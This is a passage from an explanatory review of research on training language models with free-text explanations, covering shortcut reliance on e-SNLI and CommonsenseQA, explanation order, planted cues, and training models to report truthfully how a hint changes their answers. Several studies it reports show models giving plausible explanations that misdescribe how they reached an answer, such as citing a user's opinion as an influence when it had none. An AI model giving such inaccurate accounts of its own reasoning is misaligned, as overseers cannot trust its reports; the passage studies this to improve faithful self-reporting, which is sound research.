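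Training a model to write explanations might make it rely less on shortcuts in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to predict labels and another to write explanations, giving both only the hypothesis. On the first 100 test pairs, the label model got 66 labels right, while the explanation model got only about 7 explanations right. Shortcuts in the hypothesis therefore help little in writing a correct explanation, and a model that learns to write good ones has to use the premise. Its labels may still not depend on the premise, because the same network can compute the label from the hypothesis alone and the explanation from both sentences.

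### Early results on accuracy

In the first experiments, training a model to explain its answers had almost no effect on accuracy. Camburu and colleagues used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, with the human explanations that e-SNLI adds to it. Over five training runs, their model averaged 84.01% test accuracy when trained on labels alone and 83.96% when it also learned to explain. On two other inference datasets, with no further training, learning to explain raised accuracy by 0.27 and 0.16 points, well within the variation between runs.

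Learning to explain changed the model's encoder. Camburu and colleagues took sentence representations from an encoder trained with explanations and from one trained only on labels, and used them as features for ten other language tasks, such as classifying film reviews. The encoder trained with explanations did significantly better on four tasks and significantly worse on one. But only about 35% of the model's explanations were right in a sample of test pairs that it had labelled correctly.

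In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5, a pretrained text-to-text model, to write a label followed by an explanation, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Human raters judged that 90% of the largest model's e-SNLI explanations supported its labels, compared with 78% of the human annotators' explanations. Yet accuracy stayed roughly constant when the researchers kept all the labels but removed all except 100 of the explanations from the training data. They warned that the model might just be making up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

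*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared four ways of training a smaller T5 on explanations, two of which conditioned the explanation on the label. It used SNLI and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. The largest changes in accuracy were drops of 0.47 points on SNLI (p = 0.31) and 2.10 points on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.33), neither of which was statistically significant. The CommonsenseQA figure comes from only about 1,000 questions, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

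Hase and Bansal called this pattern "surprising and possibly concerning". A model could learn to write coherent explanations, but this seemed to have no influence on how it did the task. However, their evidence was task accuracy, and a model's reliance on shortcuts can change without much change in its accuracy.

### Tests on which shortcuts fail

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) looked for such changes in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of each of T5, BART and GPT-2, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters, either on labels alone or on labels followed by explanations. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 examples from e-SNLI for natural language inference, and between 1,000 and 7,598 for CommonsenseQA. They repeated each inference setting with five random seeds and each CommonsenseQA setting with ten,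 training more than 700 models in all. They avoided the standard release of T5 because it had already been trained on the SNLI labels, which would have made the effect of the amount of data harder to measure.

Two of their tests, HANS and CAD, came from outside SNLI. HANS uses sentence pairs built from templates to catch models that rely on surface form. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge", even though the sentences use the same words, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment gets the pair wrong. For CAD, people edited existing pairs so that the correct label changed. This is close to a direct test of reliance, because a model that ignores the edited part will keep giving the old answer.

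The other tests were subsets of the original test data. Ross, Peters and Marasović searched the training set for features that occurred with a particular label more often than by chance (a z-statistic above 2). For SNLI, the features were single words and an indicator of whether at least 80% of the words in the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. High overlap was the strongest cue, with a z-statistic of 140 for entailment. "Sleeping" scored 81 for contradiction and "outside" 78 for entailment.

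A test example went into the easy subset if its cues pointed to the correct label and into the hard subset if they pointed to a wrong one. For instance, a pair whose correct label is entailment belongs in the hard subset if its hypothesis contains "sleeping" and no other cue points to entailment. Pairs with both kinds of cue went into neither subset. Much higher accuracy on the easy subset than on the hard one suggests that a model relies on the cues. For natural language inference, there was also an existing subset of pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier had misclassified.

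The same procedure gives a weaker test for CommonsenseQA. The features were words in the answer choices, each tested for whether it tended to appear in the correct choice. The search found 43 such words, compared with 3,496 cues in SNLI, and the strongest, "fountain", had a z-statistic of only 3.5. Because many words were tested, some of the 43 may be chance associations.

### Data and model size

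When training data were scarce, training BART and GPT-2 to explain their natural language inference answers tended to make them more accurate on the tests where shortcuts fail. With more data, the effect tended to reverse. Accuracy fell on the hard subset and on the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and the gap between easy and hard examples widened. Of the four BART and GPT-2 models, only BART-large did not show this reversal.

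T5 behaved differently. Both versions did worse on HANS at every training size when trained to explain, but for T5-large the gap between easy and hard examples narrowed with 5,000 or more training examples. Ross, Peters and Marasović speculate that the difference comes from how each model family was pretrained, but could not say why that would matter.

The results on CommonsenseQA were more mixed. Explanations generally helped BART-large and GPT-2-large, but the smaller models and both T5 models tended to do worse with explanations when trained on the full training set. Most gains on the hard subset were no bigger than their standard errors, so there is no clear evidence that explanations help on this task, even with little data.

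Within each family, the larger model usually gained more from explanations or lost less. Size made no noticeable difference across families.

It is unclear why more data should turn a benefit into a harm. One possibility is that a small network has to divide its capacity between labelling and explaining, and that this does more harm once there are enough labels to train a good classifier. That would fit the smaller losses in larger models but would not explain their larger gains, because in the linear theory of shared layers, more capacity allows each task to be learned separately, which reduces both the help and the harm that one task does to the other.

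Ross, Peters and Marasović also checked whether the measures agreed by correlating, across settings, how much explanations changed each one. Correlations between changes in ordinary test accuracy and changes in the robustness measures were as low as 0.50 in magnitude, and the correlation between changes on HANS and CAD was only 0.27. So neither the early null results on accuracy nor results on any single challenge set settle whether explanations change what a model relies on.

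### Real and shuffled explanations

Training on explanations might help regardless of their content, because producing any extra text could act as regularisation, making the model less likely to overfit the labels. To test this, Ross, Peters and Marasović shuffled the explanations among the training examples, so that each input was paired with an explanation written for a different input. The table gives their results for BART-large with 1,000 e-SNLI examples, as means over five seeds with standard errors.

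| Test | Labels only | Change with real explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test set | 84.62 | +1.05 ± 0.21 | −0.59 ± 0.37 |
| CAD | 71.20 | +1.75 ± 0.34 | −2.11 ± 0.45 |
| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 ± 0.19 | +0.86 ± 0.52 |
| Pairs a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 73.68 | +1.56 ± 0.40 | −1.81 ± 0.50 |
| Hard subset | 73.82 | +2.04 ± 0.91 | −2.51 ± 1.60 |
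| Gap between easy and hard subsets | 14.70 | −2.04 ± 1.93 | +4.15 ± 2.85 |

Every measure except HANS improved with real explanations and got worse with shuffled ones, so the gain depends on the content of the explanations, not just the extra text. HANS provides little evidence here because it has two possible answers and the label-only model was at chance.

The changes in accuracy on the two subsets suggest a shift in how much the model relies on the cues. Accuracy on the easy subset, calculated by adding the gap to accuracy on the hard subset, was 88.52% both with labels only and with real explanations, so the whole gain came from examples where the cues mislead. With shuffled explanations, accuracy rose to 90.16% on the easy subset and fell on the hard one, as expected if the model relied more on the cues.

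But these effects are small. The hard subset contains a few hundred pairs, so a change of 2.04 points amounts to fewer than ten answers per model. The standard errors reflect variation between training runs but not the choice of test pairs. The evidence from CAD and the hypothesis-only subset is more convincing because the changes in both directions are at least 3.5 times their standard errors.

Three other models gave broadly similar results with 1,000 examples. On the hard subset, real explanations raised BART-base's accuracy by 1.41 points and GPT-2-medium's by 3.61, while shuffled ones lowered BART-base's by 4.40 and did not change GPT-2-medium's. Real explanations did not improve T5-large on this subset (−0.42 ± 1.11). On HANS, T5-large lost 1.13 points with real explanations and gained 3.02 with shuffled ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that good explanations teach a model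 to ignore surface form.

Training on shuffled explanations may also harm the model rather than just fail to help it. An e-SNLI explanation nearly always reveals its label, so if the shuffle ignored the labels, about two thirds of the explanations would have supported a wrong label. The comparison shows that matching explanations work better than mismatched ones, but not how much of the gain over labels alone could come from harmless extra text.

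### Reasons for the right answer and against the wrong ones

The CommonsenseQA explanations come in several kinds, which let researchers compare their content. For the question of where you would get a dog if you do not have one, the correct choice is "pet store". A positive explanation gives a reason for the correct choice, in this case that pet stores sell animals. A negative explanation gives a reason against each of the other choices, for instance that the dog at a neighbour's house already belongs to the neighbour. A combined explanation puts both in one paragraph.

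With 1,000 examples, positive explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard subset by 2.2 points (± 1.0), from 49.0%. Combined explanations lowered it by 1.7 (± 1.2) and negative ones by 3.7 (± 1.8). On the full test set, the changes were +2.2, −2.3 and −4.1 points, respectively.

This is a little surprising, since a reason that rules out the alternatives seems to contain more information about the task. Ross, Peters and Marasović suggest that the important factor is how closely the explanation relates to the correct answer. Most of a negative explanation is about the wrong choices, so after writing the answer "pet store", the model has to learn to write about parks and rugs.

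Length is another possible cause. Positive explanations average 29 tokens, while negative and combined ones average about 60. Ross, Peters and Marasović cut the negative and combined explanations to at most 96 tokens, the maximum for positive ones, and these explanations still did worse than labels alone. But that limit does not shorten a typical 60-token explanation, so negative and combined explanations probably remained about twice as long as positive ones on average. The control rules out an effect of very long explanations but not of length in general.

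The ranking also does not hold for every model. Negative explanations gave the lowest test accuracy of the three kinds in all four models that Ross, Peters and Marasović compared, but GPT-2-medium gained slightly more from combined explanations than from positive ones (2.6 points against 2.3 on the full test set).

### Twice as many training inputs

The comparison with label-only training has a confound. Ross, Peters and Marasović trained the self-rationalising models on each example twice, once with only the label as the target and once with the label and the explanation, so these models saw 2n training inputs for n examples while the label-only model saw n. They chose this design because it gave better accuracy and robustness in initial experiments than using the n explained examples alone. They suspected that the models overfitted to writing explanations without the label-only copies.

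As a result, the self-rationalising models saw every label twice in each pass through the data. They used the same batch size as the label-only models, so they also made twice as many weight updates per pass. Training ended when validation accuracy stopped improving or after 50 passes, so the limit allowed the self-rationalising models up to twice as much training. This extra training on the labels could explain some of the difference between the two kinds of model. It might help an undertrained model when there is little data but fit the cues in SNLI more tightly when there is a lot, which would also look like a benefit that turns into a harm.

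The models trained on shuffled explanations also saw 2n inputs, so the doubling cannot explain why real explanations did better than shuffled ones. The doubling could still account for part of the gain over labels alone, because in the shuffled models any benefit from the extra updates may have offset some of the harm from mismatched explanations. Training a label-only model on two copies of each example would separate the two effects. This control would be most useful at the larger training sizes, where the shuffled control was not run.

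### Larger models and machine-written explanations

Later work has mostly used explanations written by large language models to train smaller ones, a form of distillation. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trains one model to produce the label and the explanation as separate tasks. A prefix on the input tells the model which to produce, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, as in the joint e-SNLI model. The model can then predict labels without writing any explanation. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) put both in a single output and found that the smaller model did better when the explanation came after the label than before it. Since the model can stop after the label, this benefit must again come from how training changed its weights. When the explanation came first, *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that adding explanations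 lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks.

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) found a more consistent benefit in *Regularization Through Reasoning* with Mistral-7B, which is about nine times the size of the largest model Ross, Peters and Marasović used. They trained it to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. In all 18 combinations of dataset and rated quality, training on scores and machine-written explanations gave a lower test loss on the scores than training on scores alone.

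Shah and colleagues also replaced the explanations with random words. Words drawn from the dictionary helped little and sometimes hurt slightly, but words drawn from the real explanations usually helped. On one set of chatbot conversations, the mean squared error for naturalness was 0.0184 with no explanations, 0.0170 with random words from the real explanations and 0.0126 with the real explanations themselves, so the random words gave about a quarter of the improvement. This supports a limited role for regularisation. The shuffled e-SNLI explanations could not show such a role because they often argued for the wrong label, a problem that random words avoid.

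These results measure accuracy, not reliance, because Shah and colleagues did not test their models on data where a shortcut stops predicting the score. They also do not state explicitly whether the score came before the explanation. Their models transferred well to the other conversation datasets, but the same group of language models produced all the scores, so any bias in that group's ratings would carry over.

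Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, did put the label first and include HANS, one of 19 test datasets that differed from the training data. They fine-tuned T5-large and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to label and explain. Of the four models they compared dataset by dataset, the best on HANS was an OLMo model trained on 128 fact-checking examples per class, which scored 65.9 on macro F1, an average of accuracy-like scores over the classes. An OLMo model trained on the same number of e-SNLI examples scored 51.7. Learning to explain evidently does not guarantee that a larger model stops relying on surface form. But Yang and colleagues were studying how well explanations transfer and did not compare these models with label-only versions, so their scores do not show whether the explanations helped or hurt. The evidence for the reversal with more data therefore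 still comes only from models with under a billion parameters.

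## Training a language model to describe its own behaviour

A human explanation takes no account of how the model trained on it reaches its answers. The e-SNLI sentence about the stick is the same whether the model reaches "contradiction" through the stick or through a shortcut in the hypothesis. Training can instead use a true statement about the model, for example that its answer would change from A to B without a certain hint. This makes a useful comparison because researchers can check the statement by running the model with and without the hint, as Zhou and colleagues did for their disclosures. The statement is not a human explanation, since it gives no reason for the correct label and may describe a wrong answer.

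Training a model to describe itself changes the same weights that produce its answers, so a description that was true at the start may be false by the end. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, set this problem aside by treating the original model as fixed and training a copy to explain it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, asked whether, when the two models behave differently, the trained copy describes its own behaviour or that of the original model, which supplied its training targets.

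### Statements about a removed cue

Guo and colleagues start with an input that contains a cue, such as an exam question with the line "Hint: A". They record the model's answers with and without the cue, then use a template to turn the two answers into a question and a target reply. The question is how the answer would change without the cue. The reply states whether the answer would change and what it would be. If the model chose A with the hint and B without it, the target reply is that the response would change to B. The model's reply counts as a match only if both parts are correct.

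The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, separately on three tasks. The first used about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and the cue was a hint naming one option. In the second, the model judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, and the cue was a system prompt presenting the writer as a third person rather than the user. The third task concerned refusals. Its cue was a system prompt giving the user a role, such as an assistant in an after-school programme for children, and another language model judged whether Qwen had refused or complied.

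Training minimises

L = E[−log p(e|q)] + λ · E[KL(p₀(y|x) ‖ p(y|x))],

where q is the question about the cue, e is the target reply, y is the model's answer to an ordinary input x, p is the model in training and p₀ is the original model. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for imitating a text, the same kind of loss that trains models on human-written explanations. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's answers have the same probabilities as the original's and grows as they move apart. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

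The KL term penalises departures from the original model's behaviour, whether that behaviour was good or bad. If the original model followed hints, the term penalises the trained model for no longer following them. So this objective should leave the model's reliance unchanged and change only its reports about it.

### Reports that follow current behaviour

Before training, Qwen3-8B gave the right reply only 14–18% of the time when prompted with a few examples. After training on MMLU, its replies to held-out questions matched the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time and its own current behaviour about 88% of the time, even though every training target described the original model.

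The two scores differ because the KL term reduced but did not eliminate the drift in behaviour. Where old and current behaviour called for different replies, the model's reply matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for MMLU, 82% for the moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They also found it on MMLU in four other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

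Without the KL term, the model's replies instead fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own. Its behaviour had also changed much more. During training on MMLU, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's on about 54% of examples, compared with about 86% with the KL term.

Almost all of that extra drift was in the answers given with the hint present. The answers without the hint hardly changed, so the hint's effect on the answers must have changed. Training on explanations alone therefore altered the model's reliance on the cue, but this was a side effect that the loss did not target, and the model's reports did not change to match. The match scores don't show whether the model began to follow hints more or less often.

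The coupling may exist only because training made the model's behaviour easier to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found something similar on one benchmark. Models' self-reports became more accurate after fine-tuning, but so did predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models, because fine-tuning had made each model more typical.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the trained model's new behaviour was easier to learn by training a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to describe it. The fresh copy's descriptions matched 78.5% of the trained model's behaviour, the same score the trained model had achieved when describing the original model. The new behaviour was therefore no easier to learn, which means that ease of learning does not explain why the trained model scored 88% when describing itself. The trained model was also accurate both when the hint mattered and when it did not,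 so it was not giving the same reply every time.

### Tracing the answer and the report inside the model

If a model's report comes from the same internal computation as its answer, changing that computation should affect both. Guo and colleagues tested this on MMLU with activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another run and measures the effect on the output.

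They paired prompts that had the same hint but different outcomes, so that removing the hint would change the model's answer to one prompt but not to the other. They then copied activations from one prompt, the donor, into the other, the recipient, one layer and token position at a time. They did this once while the model answered the question and once while it reported on the hint. In each case they measured

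effect = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_recipient) / (ℓ_donor − ℓ_recipient),

where ℓ is the model's score for an output before it becomes a probability. The effect is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the donor's output.

In the model trained with the KL term, patching the positions that changed the answer also tended to change the report, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the term and about 0.20 in the original model. In the two-feature example, training on explanations could affect the label only if both outputs used the same hidden unit. The patching result suggests that a real network can learn to share computation in this way, and that it shares more when training keeps its behaviour steady.

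However, this test used only the answer the model gives when the hint is present. A correct report also depends on the answer it would give without the hint, and the evidence for that answer is weaker. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test with it, the two effects were correlated if the donor was a prompt where the hint mattered, but not if the donor was a prompt where the hint didn't matter. They could not explain this asymmetry. This version was also noisier, because the two runs no longer shared the tokens being patched, and its largest effects were about half the size.

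### When coupling appears

Guo and colleagues proposed that coupling depends on the training targets agreeing with the model's current behaviour throughout training. Several experiments on MMLU support this. When they varied λ, coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, roughly where the model's behaviour began to stay close to the original.

They also tested whether coupling depended on how well the targets matched the model's behaviour or on how close the model stayed to the original. At every training step they rebuilt the targets so that a chosen fraction matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were randomly wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the targets matched. At 60% or below, the replies became inaccurate about both old and current behaviour. The model stayed about equally far from the original in all these runs, so closeness to the original could not explain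 the difference.

The targets can come from a different model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on statements about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the KL term kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original. The two models' statements agreed on only 53% of examples. The trained Qwen's replies still matched its own behaviour better than that of either original model, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

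That result is hard to reconcile with the 70% threshold, since 53% agreement should have been too low. The learning rate may partly explain this. The experiment with rebuilt targets used five times the usual rate, because the wrong targets barely reduced accuracy at the usual one. The threshold is therefore probably specific to that setup.

Two other results count more directly against the hypothesis, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge:

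- Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from the behaviour its targets described, which should have weakened coupling. Instead, the gap between the two scores widened. At the lowest rate tested there was no gap.
- With LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, behaviour drifted less than in full fine-tuning, which should have favoured coupling. But none appeared until the rank of the matrices, which limits how complex the update can be, reached 96.

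Both results would make sense if coupling the report to the answer also required a large change to the weights, perhaps because a small change can fit the targets without coupling the two. Guo and colleagues suggest something similar for the learning rate, but nobody has tested it.

The method also requires the model's behaviour to vary. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request regardless of the user's role, "would not change" is almost always the correct reply, and the model can learn to repeat it without learning anything about itself. The model never learned to report that removing the role would turn compliance into refusal, because this happened so rarely in the refusal data.

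### Behaviour learned from other data

Guo and colleagues tested whether coupling covers more than the small drift that explanation training itself causes, since it would otherwise be of little use. They trained Qwen3-8B on the MMLU statements while also teaching it answers to invented nonsense questions, with no statements about those answers. The model then described its behaviour on the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A model trained on the statements but not on the nonsense answers described that behaviour correctly only at chance level. In other runs they mixed in ordinary training data, such as warm, empathetic replies, which tend to make a model more sycophantic. The model's reports again fitted its changed behaviour better than its original behaviour.

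It is less clear whether a model has any special access to its own workings. The usual test is to train a second model on the same data about the first and compare how well each predicts the first. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no difference with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whichever of the two was being predicted. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for the model predicting itself. Li and colleagues did find an advantage, as did *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which trained a separate "observer" role within a model to answer questions about the model's conduct. The observer scored 0.907 at detecting misbehaviour, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

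Even a clear advantage would not establish introspection in a strong sense. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that strong introspection also requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, which accurate reports alone cannot demonstrate. Guo and colleagues do not claim strong introspection, and use "introspection" only for reports that match behaviour.

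### Human reasons as targets

When a model gets the right answer through a shortcut, a human explanation of that answer misdescribes how the model reached it, so training the model to write the explanation rewards a false report. If the link between a model's explanations and its answers depends on whether the training targets match the model's behaviour, human explanations should become tied to its answers only where the model already relies on the features they name. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used human-written explanations.

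The form of the training target also matters. Karvonen and colleagues used an AI agent to find unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real prompts and identify its cause by editing the prompts and rerunning the model. They made two kinds of target from these investigations, yes-or-no answers about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour and open-ended reports on its causes. They then tested the trained models on moral judgements where the user had stated an opinion.

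After yes-or-no training, Qwen3-8B reported that the opinion had affected its verdict in 82% of the cases where it had and 9% of those where it had not. After training on open-ended reports, the form that human free-text explanations also take, it cited the opinion as an influence in 84% and 82% of cases, respectively. It had learned to give a plausible kind of reason but not when that reason applied. With hints on MMLU questions, the yes-or-no model distinguished these cases much less well (83% and 53%), and the open-ended model still did not distinguish them (59% and 58%). A model with 397 billion parameters did better with open-ended training, at 61% and 31% for opinions and 70% and 29% for hints.

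A model that follows a bad hint and accurately says so meets both parts of Guo and colleagues' objective. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar KL penalty and kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. They suggest this is useful in practice because developers could add explanation training as the last stage of training without disturbing the behaviour they had already trained.

Training has to update a model's behaviour to bring it into line with an explanation, as developers try to do with documents about how a model should act. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) scored how well a model's response fits a rule the model has stated about itself. Training can raise this score by changing either the rule or the response. When they trained the rules, another model's success at using them to predict refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When they trained the responses, the failure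 rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

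## Explanations written before the answer: training sets with a planted cue

If a language model writes its explanation before its label, the explanation becomes part of what the model reads when it answers. With x as the input, e as the explanation and y as the label, the probability of the output is

p(e|x,θ) · p(y|x,e,θ).

The explanation is a target in the first factor and an input in the second. The model predicts the label after the human explanation during training and after its own explanation at test time. If the label comes first, the explanation can affect the answer only through the shared parameters θ.

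Writing the explanation first does not force the model to use it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a route from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer from a shortcut directly from prompt to answer. Both routes stay open because the model still has access to the prompt when it produces the answer.

Writing the explanation first gives more weight to whichever feature the explanation is based on, as the two-feature classifier shows. Suppose the model again answers with (x₁ + x₂ + e)/3, where e is the value stated in the explanation, but now has to work out e itself. Without an explanation, the model could only guess on examples with x₂ flipped. If it gets e from x₁, the output on these examples is x₁/3 and the answer is right. If it gets e from the shortcut, x₂, the output is −x₁/3 and the answer is wrong.

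As results from the hypothesis-only models for e-SNLI suggested, a model often can't write a human-like explanation from a shortcut alone. Even if a claim's length perfectly predicted its label, a model would need the claim's content to write, as one annotator did, that the Liberty Bell is famous for the large crack in its side.

### A cue that always matches the label

*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) tested this order on shortcuts of known strength. It used four datasets, each with human free-text explanations and two possible labels. The model judges whether a claim is true in CREAK, which of two sentences makes more sense in ComVE, and whether a social media post is offensive in SBIC. For e-SNLI, the paper reduced the labels to entailment or no entailment.

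For each dataset, they built training sets of 1,000 examples in which a cue matched the label perfectly, by selecting examples without editing any text. When the cue was sentence length, they took 500 examples with one label that were longer than the median and 500 with the other label that were not. The other general cues were a first verb in the present tense, a first noun in the plural, and membership of one of two clusters that an algorithm formed from numerical representations of the texts. A person reading the examples would be unlikely to notice the clusters. The 500 test examples came from the original data, where these cues are mostly poor predictors of the label.

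Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each set, once to output only the label and once to output the explanation and then the label. They also trained both versions on 1,000 examples without a planted cue. They measured how much accuracy drops when the training set contains the cue, and how strongly the model's answers correlate with the cue. The correlation is 1 if the answer always follows the cue and 0 if the two are unrelated. It is close to a measure of reliance, although it compares different texts and does not change the cue within a single text.

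The table shows both measures for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, averaged over the four general cues.

| Dataset | Accuracy drop, label only | Accuracy drop, explanation first | Correlation with cue, label only | Correlation with cue, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 15.1 | 6.0 | 0.540 | 0.232 |
| e-SNLI | 20.3 | 4.9 | 0.494 | 0.179 |
| SBIC | 10.6 | 4.2 | 0.372 | 0.287 |
| ComVE | 5.1 | 3.9 | 0.140 | 0.095 |

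The SBIC row is recalculated from the results for individual cues, because the averages that Ludan and colleagues printed for that dataset do not match those results. The main discrepancy is in the last column, where they printed 0.161. The effect of explanations on SBIC is therefore weaker than in their summary. On ComVE, explanations could not reduce Davinci's use of the cues much, because it hardly used them even without explanations.

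The effect is large on CREAK and e-SNLI, much larger than in any of the label-first experiments on natural shortcuts. In the most extreme case, the cue was the presence of words like "woman" or "girl" in an e-SNLI premise. The label-only model scored 55.8%, barely above chance, and its answers had a correlation of 0.684 with the cue. The model that wrote explanations first scored 86.6%, and its answers had a correlation of 0.080 with the cue.

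Writing explanations first barely reduced the correlation with another cue (from 0.991 to 0.915), and accuracy fell from 42.6% to 38.3%. In this case, every offensive post in the SBIC training set mentioned a username and no harmless post did. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the cue was too easy to pick up, since the model only had to detect an "@" sign. The form of the explanations may also matter, because the explanation for a harmless post can be as generic as "this post does not imply anything offensive". A model can decide whether to write that sentence by looking for the "@" sign, as in the two-feature example where e comes from the shortcut.

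### Stronger cues and more data

Explanations help only if the shortcut is strong. Ludan and colleagues varied the correlation between the cluster cue and the e-SNLI label by adding examples that broke the pattern. At a correlation of 0.6, the label-only model scored 85.8%, against 82.8% for the model that explained first. The model that explained first led by 2.8 points at 0.8 and by 18.4 points at 1.0. Few natural shortcuts predict a label this well, and Ludan and colleagues acknowledge that their planted cues may be stronger than those in real data.

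With 4,000 training examples and a perfect cue, the gap grew to 28.8 points (87.6% against 58.8%). The label-only model did slightly worse with more data, presumably because it learned the cue more thoroughly, while the model trained with explanations improved. In the label-first experiments on inference, explanations tended to go from helping to hurting as the amount of data grew. The difference could come from the order of label and explanation, the size of the models or the strength of the cue. Ludan and colleagues also trained on the larger sets for one pass instead of four and at a higher learning rate.

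### The cost, especially in small models

Without a planted cue in the training data, explanations lowered Davinci's accuracy by 1.4 to 4.0 points on three of the four datasets and raised it by 0.8 points on CREAK. The accuracy drop compares each model with its own performance without a cue, so it doesn't include these losses. With a cue, explanations raised Davinci's absolute accuracy by an average of 6.3 points across the four datasets.

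The same calculation gives a gain of 1.8 points for Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model (2.7 billion parameters), 5.1 for Babbage (6.7 billion) and 8.4 for Curie (13 billion). Davinci, with 175 billion, gained less than Curie, probably because it already relied less on the cues. Its label-only answers had an average correlation of 0.39 with the cues, compared with 0.56 for Curie.

For small models, the accuracy drop can be badly misleading. On ComVE, explanations reduced Ada's drop from 29.9 points to 1.3, mainly because they cut its accuracy without a cue from 79.2% to 52.4%, which left almost no room for a further fall. With a cue, Ada's accuracy was 49.4% without explanations and 51.2% with them, and the correlation with the cue fell only from 0.884 to 0.827.

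Correlation with the cue has a similar weakness, because it is also low when a model answers at random. When T5-base (220 million parameters) explained before answering on e-SNLI, its correlation with the cues halved, from 0.505 to 0.248, but its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 45.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Without a planted cue, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 55.6%. Models of this size lost little accuracy on inference when they gave the label first, likely because a poor explanation written first can lead the model to a wrong answer. In *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a video-language model with 2 billion parameters also did worse when trained to write the reason first, and developed a bias towards the last answer option.

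### Explanations that belong to other examples

To test whether the content of the explanations matters, Ludan and colleagues gave each training example an explanation written for a different example with the same label. They did this for three of the cues on CREAK and e-SNLI. Averaged over both datasets, accuracy rose by 2.85 points over label-only training, a little over a quarter of the 10.25-point gain from matching explanations.

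That fraction is uncertain, though the advantage of the right explanations is still clear. For e-SNLI with the present-tense cue, the label-only model's accuracy is 85.8% in this comparison but 76.0% in the main results. Using the main results for both kinds of model would make the two gains 4.5 and 11.7 points. Ludan and colleagues give no standard errors, and with 500 test examples, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 2 points.

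The printed average correlations with the cue mix positive and negative values, so they can understate the strength of the correlation. Irrelevant explanations appear to reduce it more than the right explanations do, to 0.116 compared with 0.253 on CREAK and to 0.134 compared with 0.192 on e-SNLI. But the 0.116 on CREAK is the average of 0.457 for sentence length, 0.319 for present tense and −0.427 for the clusters, and the negative value nearly cancels the one for sentence length.

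A correlation of −0.427 does not mean that the model ignored the cue. The clustering algorithm numbers its two clusters arbitrarily, so the sign may only reflect a different numbering in that run. Averaging the absolute values gives:

| Dataset | Label only | Irrelevant explanations | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| e-SNLI | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

On this measure, the irrelevant explanations reduced reliance on the cue by at most about half as much as the right ones did, which agrees much better with the accuracy figures.

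Ludan and colleagues speculate that irrelevant explanations help by distracting the model from the cue. Another possibility is that an explanation from the same label class still reveals the label. During training, the model can then predict the label from the explanation before it and needs the cue less for that prediction. It still has to generate the right kind of explanation, though, and it can use the cue to do so.

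The benefit may also have nothing to do with what the model reads before answering. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a small safety classifier to give its verdict before its reasons. Training on reasons taken from other prompts with the same verdict still produced 60% of the accuracy gain from training on the right reasons.

### Changed weights or an answer steered by text

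Training on explanations could have reduced reliance on the cue in two ways. It could have changed the weights so that the model would use the cue less even if it answered immediately. Or it could have left the weights that link the cue to the answer much the same, while the explanation the model writes at test time leads it to a different answer. Ludan and colleagues always compare a model that writes an explanation first with one that was never trained to write any, so the two models differ both in their training and in whether they explain before answering. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a model trained to answer before explaining, or a model trained on explanations that has to answer without one.

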